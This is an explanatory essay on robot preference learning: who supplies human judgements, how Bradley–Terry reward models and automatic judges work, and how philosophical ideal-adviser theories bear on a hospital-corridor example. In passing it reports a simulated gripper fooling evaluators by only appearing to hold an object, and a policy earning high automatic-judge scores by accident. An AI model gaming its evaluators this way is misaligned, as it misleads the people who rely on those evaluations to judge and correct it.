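# Whose preferences should define good robot behaviour: annotators, careful operators, users or the public

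## How do human judgements shape a robot's behaviour?

Preference learning trains robots and other software on people's judgements about behaviour. A person watches two recordings of a robot attempting a task and picks the better one. After many such choices, engineers adjust the robot so that it does more of what people picked. Engineers like the method because much of what makes a robot safe or pleasant to be near, such as a gentle grip or a comfortable distance from passers-by, is easy to recognise but hard to write down. But the people choosing are often hired raters or researchers, and many of them will never run the robot, live with it or share a street with it. Whoever sets up the training also decides, on purpose or by default, whose judgement counts.

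### A robot and a patient in a corridor

In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital robot carrying medicines to a ward meets a patient with a walking frame in a corridor. It can pass her at speed with half a metre to spare, or stop and wait until she has gone by. Neither choice ends in a collision. *From Learning to Relearning*, a paper on bias in robot navigation, includes a case study in which medicine-carrying robots share hallways with people using crutches and walking frames, staff rushing to emergencies, relatives and visitors.

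Several people could have a view on what the robot should do. An annotator, who rates the robot from outside the situation, sees a few seconds of video with a visible gap and no accident. The operator runs or supervises the robot, is responsible for the result, and knows how well it brakes on a polished floor. The patient knows how steady she feels today. If the robot is bringing her own medicine, she is its user; otherwise she is a bystander, like the visitor walking behind her. The hospital pays for the robot and wants its deliveries on time. Any member of the public outside the hospital may be a patient there next year, and some already share pavements with similar machines. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked beside street delivery robots, found a consistent pattern of people making way for the robot.

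In hospitals, these people judge robots by different standards. MultiCare, a health system in Tacoma, Washington, brought in delivery robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. Nurses said the robots "got in the way", while administrators objected on financial grounds, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. A blog post, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, relays older complaints about a hospital robot named TUG, including one from a worker who stood aside for patients and resented that the robot "just barrels right on". The post, a second-hand account, also says that staff on a relaxed post-natal ward got on well with the same settings that staff on a busy oncology ward found demanding.

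Waiting is not clearly the right answer either. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reviews earlier hallway experiments in which people felt that a robot passing close to them invaded their space, and that a very wide detour was inefficient. In a small pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a robot that stopped, kept to one side throughout, or started in the middle and moved aside. They preferred the robot that moved aside, but found it uncomfortably close when it reacted at six metres, and some found it confusing when it reacted at ten metres. The researchers had asked them to imagine using the delivery service, so they answered as users rather than bystanders.

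### Demonstrations, written rules and preference labels

Human judgement gets into a robot by three main routes, and most projects mix them.

A robot can learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and the robot copies it. An operator could teach the hospital robot to wait by steering it through fifty corridor encounters and waiting each time. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate version for a humanoid robot. The demonstrator wears a virtual-reality headset and a motion tracker on each ankle and holds two controllers, and the robot follows the movements of the whole body. With two hours of demonstrations per task, the robot's success rates were 93% at packing a box, 70% at inserting a bottle into a cup carrier and 53% at passing a plate from hand to hand.

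A robot that learns by copying people also picks up their habits. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that learned to pick up a bag of chips from a varied group of remote operators. It often squeezed the middle of the bag, but the person who asked for the chips wanted them whole. There are also some behaviours that people can't demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape.

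People can put their judgement into a written rule, in words or code, before the robot moves, such as "Stop within three metres of anyone using a walking aid." The transport robot in *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* already behaves similarly. It stops when it catches up with a slower walker and moves on once the person is far enough ahead. A rule can also be a scoring formula. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded a simulated robot for rotating backwards, with extra credit for height. The robot learned a backflip, but a less elegant one than it learned from about 900 human choices, which took the evaluator less than an hour.

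Preference labels are easier for people to give, because they only have to recognise good behaviour. Each label records that someone judged one rollout (one recorded attempt at a task) better than another. A success label is simpler still, a yes or no on a single rollout. In *RoboReward* (2026), human success labels raised a real robot arm's success rate from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. But success labels would not help in the corridor. The medicine arrives whether the robot passes or waits, so both rollouts count as successes, and only a comparison can separate them.

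### From ten choices to one behaviour

Training on preferences starts with a collection of rollouts. Cameras record many corridor meetings between the robot and people while the robot runs its policy, the program that turns what it senses into movement. Annotators can only choose among the recorded behaviours. In a test for *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), for example, the corridor had open rooms where the robot could pull in until a person had passed. Annotators comparing rollouts from such a corridor could not choose that manoeuvre unless a rollout showed it.

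Next, annotators see the rollouts in pairs. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, they watched clips of one to two seconds and could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The software discarded the "can't tell" pairs and stored the others with the annotator's answer.

The choices then serve to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any rollout a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

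P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of rollouts A and B, and P(A over B) is the predicted chance that a person picks A. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding a hundred to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Chess ratings also convert a gap in points into a chance of winning.

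Suppose ten annotators compare A, in which the robot passes the patient, with B, in which it waits, and eight pick A. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For this one pair, that is the gap at which the formula gives 0.8:

rA − rB = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A five–five split would give a gap of zero, and nine votes out of ten would give ln 9, about 2.20. A unanimous vote would push the gap towards infinity, which is one reason engineers add a penalty that keeps scores moderate. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score thousands of rollouts from their images, so its gap would only be close to 1.39.

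Even this stage relies on assumptions about the annotators. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. With that correction, the same eight votes out of ten imply a gap of ln 5, about 1.61.

The formula does not include who the ten annotators were or what they knew. An eight-to-two split produces 1.39 whether they were eight porters and two patients or eight patients and two porters. The result is also the same whether or not they knew that the floor was wet or that the patient had fallen the week before. This hidden context affected the labels but is missing from the data. The fit also cannot distinguish ten people who each found the choice close from eight who were certain of one answer and two who were certain of the other.

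Engineers can extend the formula with a term for the judge's circumstances, such as workload, as shown in Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. This helps only if someone recorded those circumstances.

The last step is training the policy, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and shifts towards those that score higher. This step can turn a divided vote into uniform behaviour. Passing scores higher than waiting, so a robot that simply maximises its score passes every time, and the two annotators who preferred waiting no longer influence what it does in that corridor.

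Many projects soften this with a penalty for straying from the original policy. Chen and colleagues include such a penalty in their stated aim, with a weight, β. If the robot faces a single choice between two options and the original policy passes half the time, the best policy under such an aim favours passing at odds of exp(1.39/β) to 1. The odds are 4 to 1, the same as the vote, when β is 1, and 256 to 1 when β is 0.25. β is a technical setting, but it also determines how often the robot makes the minority's choice.

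The cycle usually repeats with fresh rollouts and labels. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start, their software sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

### From simulated robots to machines that follow instructions

Learning from comparisons already had a long literature when the 2017 work made it practical for large neural networks. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human labels per task, the simulated robots came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Contractors gave most of the robot labels. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair.

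The annotators' instructions told them to "select the one in which better things happen" and defined "better" for each task. For a hopping robot, movement to the right came first and height broke ties. The preference labels therefore depended a good deal on written rules. The researchers also removed a penalty for straining the robot's joints from the tasks, because a person watching cannot see joint forces. OpenAI also acknowledged that a gripper fooled its evaluators by only appearing to hold an object.

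The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice, which the computer ran much faster than real time. On physical robots, practice is slower, and so is collecting human judgements. Wu and colleagues needed roughly a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. This delay matters because the robots now in question are mostly run by large policies that take camera images as input, and often a written instruction as well ("put the cup in the rack"). Policies that take both are called vision-language-action models.

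Much recent work therefore tries to get more training data from a small number of human judgements. Wu and colleagues used 20 human rankings to teach the software which visual features mattered to the user, then let it generate further rankings. They trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly from rankings, without reinforcement learning. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) starts with demonstrations that people have labelled by manner, such as which way the arm goes round an obstacle, and has the model label demonstrations of new tasks. When several preferences applied, the robot followed them 93.8% of the time, against 42.5% for the baselines. Both methods save labour, but they also apply a few people's judgements to situations those people never saw.

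Other researchers have changed the question people are asked. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out that when one rollout is faster and another safer, it is unclear which is better overall, which is also the corridor problem. They let annotators name their own criteria and choose the better rollout on each. For a task of moving toast to a plate, annotators comparing 295 pairs gave 41 differently worded criteria. Across the real-robot tasks, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points. Asking only which rollout is better had evidently lost a lot of information, although somebody still has to decide how to weigh speed against care.

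Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, replace video comparisons with operator interventions. An operator watches the robot work and takes over when it gets into difficulty. The software marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the correction as desirable, so the operator is the one judging the robot's behaviour.

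Chen and colleagues' humanoid project combines all three routes. After the demonstrations, one expert evaluator compared 100 pairs of rollouts, filmed from three viewpoints. A commercial AI model then proposed 12 sets of moment-by-moment scores for each rollout, using a written rubric that set the score to zero for certain visible failures. The researchers kept the scores that best matched the evaluator's choices and trained a reward model on them. Two rounds of practice raised success from 70% to 98% on the bottle task and from 53% to 96% on the plate task.

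### Matching a careful operator, and whether to

Chen and colleagues describe their reward model as scoring the criteria "a human operator uses to accept or reject a rollout". The success rates do not test this, because they only measure whether the plate arrived. To find out whether someone responsible for the robot at work would have made the same 100 choices as the evaluator watching replays, researchers would need skilled operators and annotators to judge the same rollouts. They would also need to specify what kind of operator they mean, since real operators get tired and cut corners. The sensible standard is a careful operator who is skilled, attentive, informed about the robot and mindful of others.

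Even if the labels passed that test, it would still be open whether a careful operator's preference is the right target. In the corridor, a careful operator might have the robot wait, and the patient might hate that because she feels the waiting robot is hurrying her. Or the operator might correctly judge half a metre safe, and the patient might still not want a heavy robot passing her at speed. Neither of them has the facts wrong. The Stanford slides treat decisions about whom to ask, how to weigh the answers and when to override them as value choices, and that seems right here. A hospital could learn from an experiment how often annotators and careful operators agree, but it would still have to decide how much say the patient gets.

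## Who supplies the judgements today?

Recent projects that compare how well robots handle objects rarely use patients, householders or passers-by as judges. Most judges are robotics researchers, paid online workers, or members of small panels whom the researchers call experts or just annotators. Most of these projects use the judges' choices to rank policies, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and not to train them, but the data have the same form as preference data used for training. Other laboratories are likely to build on a policy that ranks well, so the judges have some influence on later robots either way.

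### Researchers who run the robot themselves

The judges with the closest view of the robot were the evaluators in *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), who came from a network of seven academic institutions. They set out objects in front of a robot arm, wrote an instruction, and ran two policies one after the other from the same starting layout, without knowing which policies they were running. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred, and wrote down why. The organisers let them decide what made a policy preferable.

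In about 67 of the 612 comparisons (11%), the preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either preferred one policy when the scores were equal or preferred the policy with the lower score. The written reasons help to explain this. One evaluator marked down a policy that succeeded with "more sluggish movements". Another preferred the policy that took an object out of a bowl and set it on the table beside the bowl, because this was "the more natural thing to do". In a drawer-closing task, the losing policy had detoured to some plastic food before finishing.

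A progress score misses all of this. The reasons seem sensible, but they come from a particular group. The paper's list of contributions includes 17 people who evaluated policies, and the acknowledgements list five more who helped, so the judges were mostly the authors. Someone who has spent years watching robot arms hesitate may value decisiveness more than a householder, who might find a slow arm reassuring.

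The network's plans for growth would keep the judging among similar people. Evaluators earn one credit for each comparison and can spend it on having their own policy compared with others. Several institutions have agreed to donate comparisons to researchers who have no robot, which lets more people enter policies without widening the group who judge them.

Before a new policy joins the pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it, ready to step in if it might damage the robot. Atreya and colleagues compare this role to a test driver's. The evaluator resembles a careful operator, but decides only whether the policy is admitted and watches mainly for danger to the hardware.

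Each comparison had a single evaluator, so the preferences don't show whether a second person would have chosen the same way. The researchers checked their ranking against one based on average progress scores over 4,284 rollouts, but the same evaluators had supplied those scores. The check therefore shows that the evaluators' preferences fit their own view of the progress on each task, but it doesn't add anyone else's view.

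### Crowd workers and the qualification quiz

In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare robot policies. The researchers turned videos of real robots into simulated scenes and ran six policies in them. Workers watched the results in side-by-side pairs, described what each robot did, then picked the better one or called a tie. They made 8,749 comparisons across 70 scenes.

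In this task the workers were annotators, although the researchers describe them as "everyday end-users", the audience that robots are meant to serve. Some of them may well own a robot one day, but the simulated robots were not doing anything for them, and they lost nothing when a robot dropped a cup.

The annotators also had to pass a test. The first ten pairs of videos had known correct answers, and anyone who got fewer than eight right could not continue. The researchers chose pairs in which one robot clearly did better. This is a good check on attention, since someone picking a video at random each time would pass only about 5% of the time.

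This quiz also turns away attentive people who disagree with its designers. Suppose half the applicants agree with the designers on 90% of the quiz pairs. The other half care more about gentle handling than about finishing the task, and agree with the designers on only 60%. About 93% of the first group would pass, compared with 17% of the second. People who put gentle handling first would make up half of the applicants but only about 15% of the judges. Any agreement among the remaining workers would then be partly a result of the quiz.

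Those percentages are invented, and the real effect may be small. If the quiz pairs mostly compare a robot that put the carrot on the plate with one that never touched it, few people would fail the quiz because of their values. Publishing the ten pairs and the pass rate would help show how large the effect is.

### Small panels with fixed criteria

Instructions can narrow the judgement further. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked the same three annotators to judge 200 pairs of videos from a standard simulated benchmark and another 200 from simulations built to match a real two-armed humanoid robot. In about two thirds of the pairs, both robots had succeeded or both had failed, so the annotators could not just pick the one that succeeded.

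The annotators had to judge by only four criteria, listed in this order: motion smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force. Under the instructions, which set no weights, smooth, steady action counted in a robot's favour and jerky or hesitant action counted against it. These criteria were for tabletop tasks such as stacking blocks. In the hospital corridor, they would give an annotator a reason to mark down the robot that stops for the patient, because stopping interrupts its movement.

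All three annotators agreed on 78.5% of the benchmark pairs and 80.0% of the others. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. Unanimity of 80% also means that any two of the annotators agreed, on average, on about 87% of pairs:

0.80 + (0.20 × 1/3) ≈ 0.87

The second term accounts for two-to-one splits, in which one of the three possible pairings of annotators still agrees. In the remaining 40 of 200 pairs, one annotator was outvoted and the majority's choice became the "human reference". The agreement is fairly strong, but the annotators had all just read that smoothness was good. Nobody knows how often they would have agreed if they had been free to choose their own criteria, as the evaluators in the university network were.

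*Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel of ten "expert annotators". They watched videos of real robot arms, knowing the task and whether the robot had succeeded, and scored each rollout from 1 to 10. The criteria were task success, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. In ambiguous cases, the experts were to consider completion first and then adjust for the other criteria. A robot that completed the task with a jolt might therefore score higher with this panel than with one whose criteria put smoothness first.

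To measure agreement, the researchers compared each expert's scores with those of the other nine. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means two sets of scores put the rollouts in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Some of the rollouts came from trained policies. The rest came from 20 human operators with "diverse backgrounds", who controlled the arms remotely to produce movements for the experts to judge.

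### What readers can learn about the judges

The four projects differ a good deal in how much they disclose.

| Project | Judges | Number | Basis for judging | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atreya and colleagues | Robotics researchers, mostly the authors | 17 named, 5 thanked for help | Their own grounds | Not measurable with one judge per pair |
| Jangir and colleagues | Online workers who passed a quiz | Not given | Better performance overall | Not given |
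| Wang and colleagues | Annotators, background not given | 3 | Four criteria, smoothness listed first | Unanimous on 78.5% and 80.0% of pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | "Experts", field not given | 10 | Four criteria, completion first in doubtful cases | Rank correlation of 0.91 |

The account of the online study covers the quiz, the website and the total of 8,749 comparisons, but it does not give the number of workers, which could be fifty or a thousand. Wang and colleagues print their annotators' instructions in full, which is unusually helpful, but they do not identify the three annotators even by occupation, so they could be laboratory colleagues or strangers. The main text of *Eval-Actions* does not specify the ten experts' fields or whether any of them were also among the 20 operators.

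These details affect what the labels mean. A robot engineer, a warehouse worker and a nurse could all apply the word "smooth" consistently and still have different movements in mind. High agreement within a panel doesn't settle what a label means, since similar people can agree for reasons that others don't share.

### From ratings to automatic judges

Several of these teams collected ratings mainly so that software could take over the judging, with the ratings as its yardstick.

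Liu and colleagues used their experts' average scores to train AutoEval, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. On test rollouts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts' scores, falling to 0.71 when both the task and the type of robot arm were new to it.

The researchers then used AutoEval to compare five policies. One of them, RDT, completed 56% of its attempts and another, ACT, completed 40%, but ACT received the higher average score from AutoEval, 3.70 against 2.43. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy can succeed more often and still be clumsy, with repeated attempts and unstable contact. Clumsiness matters, but someone who can't get up to fetch a cup might still prefer the robot that brings it more often. Through AutoEval, ten experts have in effect made that choice for people in very different positions.

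The same project produced a more transparent kind of label, based on a formula that combines task completion, smoothness, collisions and time. When the researchers set the weights by hand, the formula's scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.53 for success or failure alone. Fitting the weights to the experts' rankings raised the correlation to 0.90. The fitted weights reflect how this panel traded speed against smoothness, and in principle, someone could refit them to rankings by nurses or patients to see what changes.

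Wang and colleagues used eight existing vision-language models as automatic judges, without training them on human labels. They gave the models the same four criteria as their human annotators and had each model describe both videos before choosing between the descriptions. The two sets of instructions were nearly identical. The annotators also had to answer with a single capital letter and were told "Do NOT hallucinate".

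The models matched the annotators' majority choice on 78% to 87% of the benchmark pairs and 88.5% to 93% of the pairs from the matched simulations. An individual annotator agreed with the majority about 93% of the time in both settings, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. So on the matched simulations, the models did almost as well as a member of the panel. This is good evidence that they can apply a checklist the way three people did, but the experiment did not test whether people would have chosen that checklist.

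In the online study, Jangir and colleagues had a Gemini model score each robot's progress, and its scores ranked the six policies in the same order as the workers' choices did. This is limited evidence that the model and the workers judged alike, because two judges can produce the same ranking while disagreeing about many individual rollouts. The researchers also supplied a judgement of their own about damage. They told the model to lower the score if the robot caused "SEVERE damage" to other objects, but said that minor disturbance "can be ignored". Most engineers would probably find that reasonable for a benchmark, but the threshold would matter in a robot meant for homes, where the owner of a chipped glass might set it differently.

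Automatic judges can also reward luck. Jangir and colleagues report that one policy earned a high score on some tasks by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be.

Human ratings can serve as a yardstick even for a judge that learns nothing from people. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, began with a scripted program that completed each of seven simulated tasks 30 times. Where the successful runs barely varied, the software inferred a requirement. A peg always lines up with its hole just before it goes in, for example, while a cube placed on a target can face any way. A new rollout loses points when it strays further from these patterns than the scripted runs normally did. In simplified notation, the final score is:

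Q = g × exp(−c/2)

Here c is the average amount by which the rollout exceeded the tolerances, and g is 1 if the objects end up in the right place and 0 if they don't. A successful rollout scores 1 if it stays within all the tolerances, about 0.61 if c is 1, and about 0.37 if c is 2. An unsuccessful rollout scores 0, however neatly the robot moved.

These scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgements over all rollouts, but only 0.61 among successful ones. The drop suggests that the higher figure partly reflects easy agreement that failures are worse than successes. The score was built to measure how well a robot did a task it completed, and agreement on that was weaker. The score still beat every alternative the researchers tried.

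Genua and colleagues also used the score to select demonstrations for training a real robot. In an exploratory test, that robot succeeded more often than one trained on randomly selected demonstrations. Used this way, the score helps determine which ways of doing the task the robot will copy, and the standard it uses for a good way came from a script.

### Simulated labellers

Many experiments in preference learning have used no human judges. Researchers write a scoring formula for the task, and a program called a synthetic labeller compares the total scores of two rollouts and marks the higher one as preferred. This costs almost nothing and avoids the effects of fatigue, but the labels reflect only the judgement of the person who wrote the formula.

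In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this shortcut by comparing synthetic labellers with human ones. Their study predates most of the automatic judges described above, and its robot was a simple simulated walker learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of rollouts, and the majority answer became the human label. Both kinds of labeller supplied 1,000 labels per task, over ten rounds.

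Human labels worked better than synthetic ones at first. In the first round, when the walker was moving almost at random, both kinds of labeller judged the same rollouts. After a short period of training on the human labels, the walking policy reached 87% of the score of a policy trained directly on the formula, compared with 69% for synthetic labels. The two kinds of label performed about equally in later rounds.

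The results for human and synthetic labels diverged after the last round of labelling, as training continued. Averaged over that final stretch, policies trained on human labels reached 61% of the comparison score for standing, 80% for walking and 53% for running, while those trained on synthetic labels reached 96%, 91% and 60%. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd could no longer guide the policy as well once the rollouts resembled the target behaviour. Using only the pairs on which people strongly agreed made no meaningful difference, so high agreement does not necessarily mean that labels are more useful.

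The researchers measured success with the same formula that the synthetic labeller used, so the labeller was right by definition and any human choice that differed from it counted as an error. Some of those choices probably were errors, since telling two nearly identical strides apart is hard. But a test like this cannot distinguish people who judged badly from people who cared about something the formula left out.

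## What does it mean to ask what a careful operator would prefer?

Engineers could use three methods to find out how a careful operator would want a robot to behave. They could record what operators choose on shift. They could ask an operator who has all the relevant facts and plenty of time. Or they could set aside the operator's wishes and work out what the job requires of whoever holds it.

An operator's choice can differ from what he would choose with more information and from what his job requires. Suppose an operator on a busy shift sends a robot past a patient with a walking frame in a hospital corridor. When a nurse tells him afterwards that the patient fell last week, he says he would have waited. His job might have required him to wait even if he didn't know about the fall, since he could see the frame.

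### What operators choose on shift

Operators' choices are easy to collect because a remotely controlled robot can log every one. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that preferences are inferred this way throughout machine learning, where engineers commonly assume that people choose what they like best, apart from random error.

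An operator's errors need not be random. Suppose a hospital logs 200 corridor meetings, half on quiet shifts and half on shifts that are running late. The operators wait in 70 of the 100 quiet-shift meetings and in 20 of the 100 late-shift ones. (These figures are invented.) The Bradley–Terry formula converts them into gaps between the score for waiting and the score for passing:

- Quiet shifts: ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85
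- Late shifts: ln(0.20 / 0.80) ≈ −1.39
- Both together: ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20

If an engineer pools the log, the resulting reward model will score passing slightly higher than waiting. A robot that maximises that score will pass every time, even on quiet shifts, when the operators usually waited. Ten times as much data would give the same result, because lateness always pushes the operators' choices towards passing.

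The Stanford slides call this kind of mistake the inversion problem, which means treating behaviour as a direct reading of what a person thinks. In their example from academic reviewing, a professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, and a junior researcher with a 60-hour week writes 400-word reviews at midnight. Software that treats length as a sign of thoroughness will learn mostly from the professor.

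If the hospital records the type of shift, engineers can separate the two figures, but they still have to decide which one represents what operators prefer. Operators seem to have chosen more carefully on quiet shifts, but those on late shifts may have had a good reason to hurry, such as several patients waiting for pain relief. The log alone can't settle this, because in principle it is consistent even with operators who always choose what they like least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if the observer favours the simplest explanation.

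### What they would choose if they knew more

Asking what the operator would have chosen with better information seems an obvious improvement. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives a standard example. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. His new desire seems better, and the information seems to have made it so. The operator who hears about the patient's fall changes his mind in the same way.

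Philosophers have worked on versions of this idea for more than 250 years, mostly with art or a person's own well-being in mind. Their arguments therefore need some adapting before they apply to someone steering a robot past a stranger.

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), grants that beauty exists in the mind of the person looking and not in the object. But he argues that some qualities in objects naturally please or displease people, and that people differ in how well they detect them, so some people's reactions deserve more trust than others'. A man with a fever, for example, should not insist on his verdict about flavours. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice.

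Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Similarly, an experienced operator might say that the robot felt loose on the turn, and look foolish until a mechanic found a worn wheel.

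His condition about prejudice is less favourable to operators. A critic has to judge a work from the position of the audience it was made for. In the corridor, the patient is closest to being that audience, so an operator who judges the pass only from the control desk would fail this condition, however practised he was.

Hume also accepted that some disagreement would remain. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. By the same reasoning, a brisk operator and a patient one could both meet every condition and still choose differently. Adler (2016) raises this problem for idealised advisers in general in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*. If they can rank the options differently, someone needs a rule for combining their rankings.

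John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Its root idea, as Sobel (2009) states it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, is that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. Mill added that the majority should decide if such people disagreed. In the corridor, the people acquainted with both options are patients who have had a robot pass them closely and have also had one wait for them. The operator has usually not experienced either while using a walking frame. Mill's test therefore favours other patients over operators as judges of what is better for the patient.

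In a 1952 paper, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is morally right if an imaginary ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly at once. He is consistent, has no stake in the matter and has no passions that favour one party, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular. An ideal observer of the corridor would know how the brakes respond, how urgent the medicine is and how frightened the patient feels, and would not care about the delivery target. Nobody can consult such an observer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count ideal-observer theories among the proposals that nobody clearly knows how to put into practice.

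Richard Brandt and Peter Railton returned to the question of a person's own good. In 1979, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid confrontation with the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. An operator's urge to hurry might fade after he had watched enough footage of patients falling, but if it didn't, it would count as rational by Brandt's definition.

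Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs the reasoning that leads to Railton's version in four steps:

1. Something is good for a person if she wants it. This fails if she wants a drug and doesn't know what it will do to her.
2. It is good for her if she would want it knowing the facts about it. But she might not understand those facts, or know what the alternatives are like.
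3. It is good for her if she would want it after experiencing every life open to her, with the intelligence to understand it all and no mistakes in choosing means to her ends. But this improved person may have become too different. If she has learned to love mathematical proofs, her wish to spend the day on one says little about what is good for a labourer who never studied mathematics.
4. It is good for her if her improved self, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it.

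The last step, which Railton published in 1986, also solves a problem for engineers. Suppose that of every 100 patients the robot meets, 97 keep to their side of the corridor and three stumble into its path. An operator who knew everything would pass the 97 and wait for the three. A robot trained to copy his choices but unable to tell the patients apart would probably learn to pass them all, since that matches his choice 97% of the time. If engineers asked the same operator what he wanted the robot to do, given what it can sense, he might well tell it to wait for everyone or to creep past. It is therefore more useful to ask what an informed operator would want from a robot that knows less than he does.

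### Can one person take in everything that matters?

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), challenged full-information theories. Both argued that no single point of view could contain all the relevant experience.

The blog post *Against utilitarianism*, by Gwern, presents Sobel's argument as a series of cases. An adviser who has never lived a certain life lacks information he could get only by living it. If he lives several lives in sequence, the earlier ones colour his experience of the later ones. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he judges each with only partial knowledge and is never in a position to compare his verdicts.

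Rosati makes a similar point about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life takes a particular kind of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that they would have no settled character from which to prefer one.

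A small version of this problem arises in the corridor, where an operator who has steered the robot through 5,000 meetings can no longer be startled by it as a new patient can. If he could forget those meetings and recover the newcomer's alarm, he would also lose his feel for the brakes. The limits that these theories remove may also be part of what makes people care about things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that such limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a person's worry about a heavy machine beside her makes sense because she is easily hurt and can't see its program.

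Critics of the argument mostly reply that the theories can require less of the adviser. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern blames the assumption that the adviser must never err, and argues that any moral system would fail such a test. The post also reports Anton Tupa's reply that an adviser could judge a life accurately from facts about it, without taking on the viewpoint of the person living it. A comment under another blog post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, supports Tupa with the example of a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a wonderful idea. A good adviser should know that he would think so, but should not count the craving as a reason to give anyone heroin.

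These replies seem adequate for the corridor case. The operator can take the patient's fear into account without sharing it, and he can learn a lot about it by asking her. The objection is a more serious problem for theories that rank whole lives than for a decision about half a metre of floor space.

### Whose preference is it after the improvements?

Rosati also objected that an improved self may have no authority over the actual one, since she holds that what is good for a person must connect with something the person cares about. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. An adviser who fully understood how this felt to them would need empathy. If she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, much as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

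Rosati was not sure how far this objection goes. According to Shemmer, she allowed that the improved self could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that it addressed the concerns that led someone to seek a better-informed view. Others rejected her starting point. Sarch (2011) argues that something might be good for a person who is incapable of caring about it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts personal ideals among people's motives, which would let an adviser appeal to the kind of person someone hopes to become.

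The objection has little force for operators. A standard of care has to apply even to people who don't want to meet it, so a careless operator can't excuse himself by saying that the careful operator is somebody else. The objection is more serious when someone idealises the patient. A hospital could argue that she wouldn't mind the half metre if she knew the robot's excellent safety record, but the actual patient may know the record and still mind.

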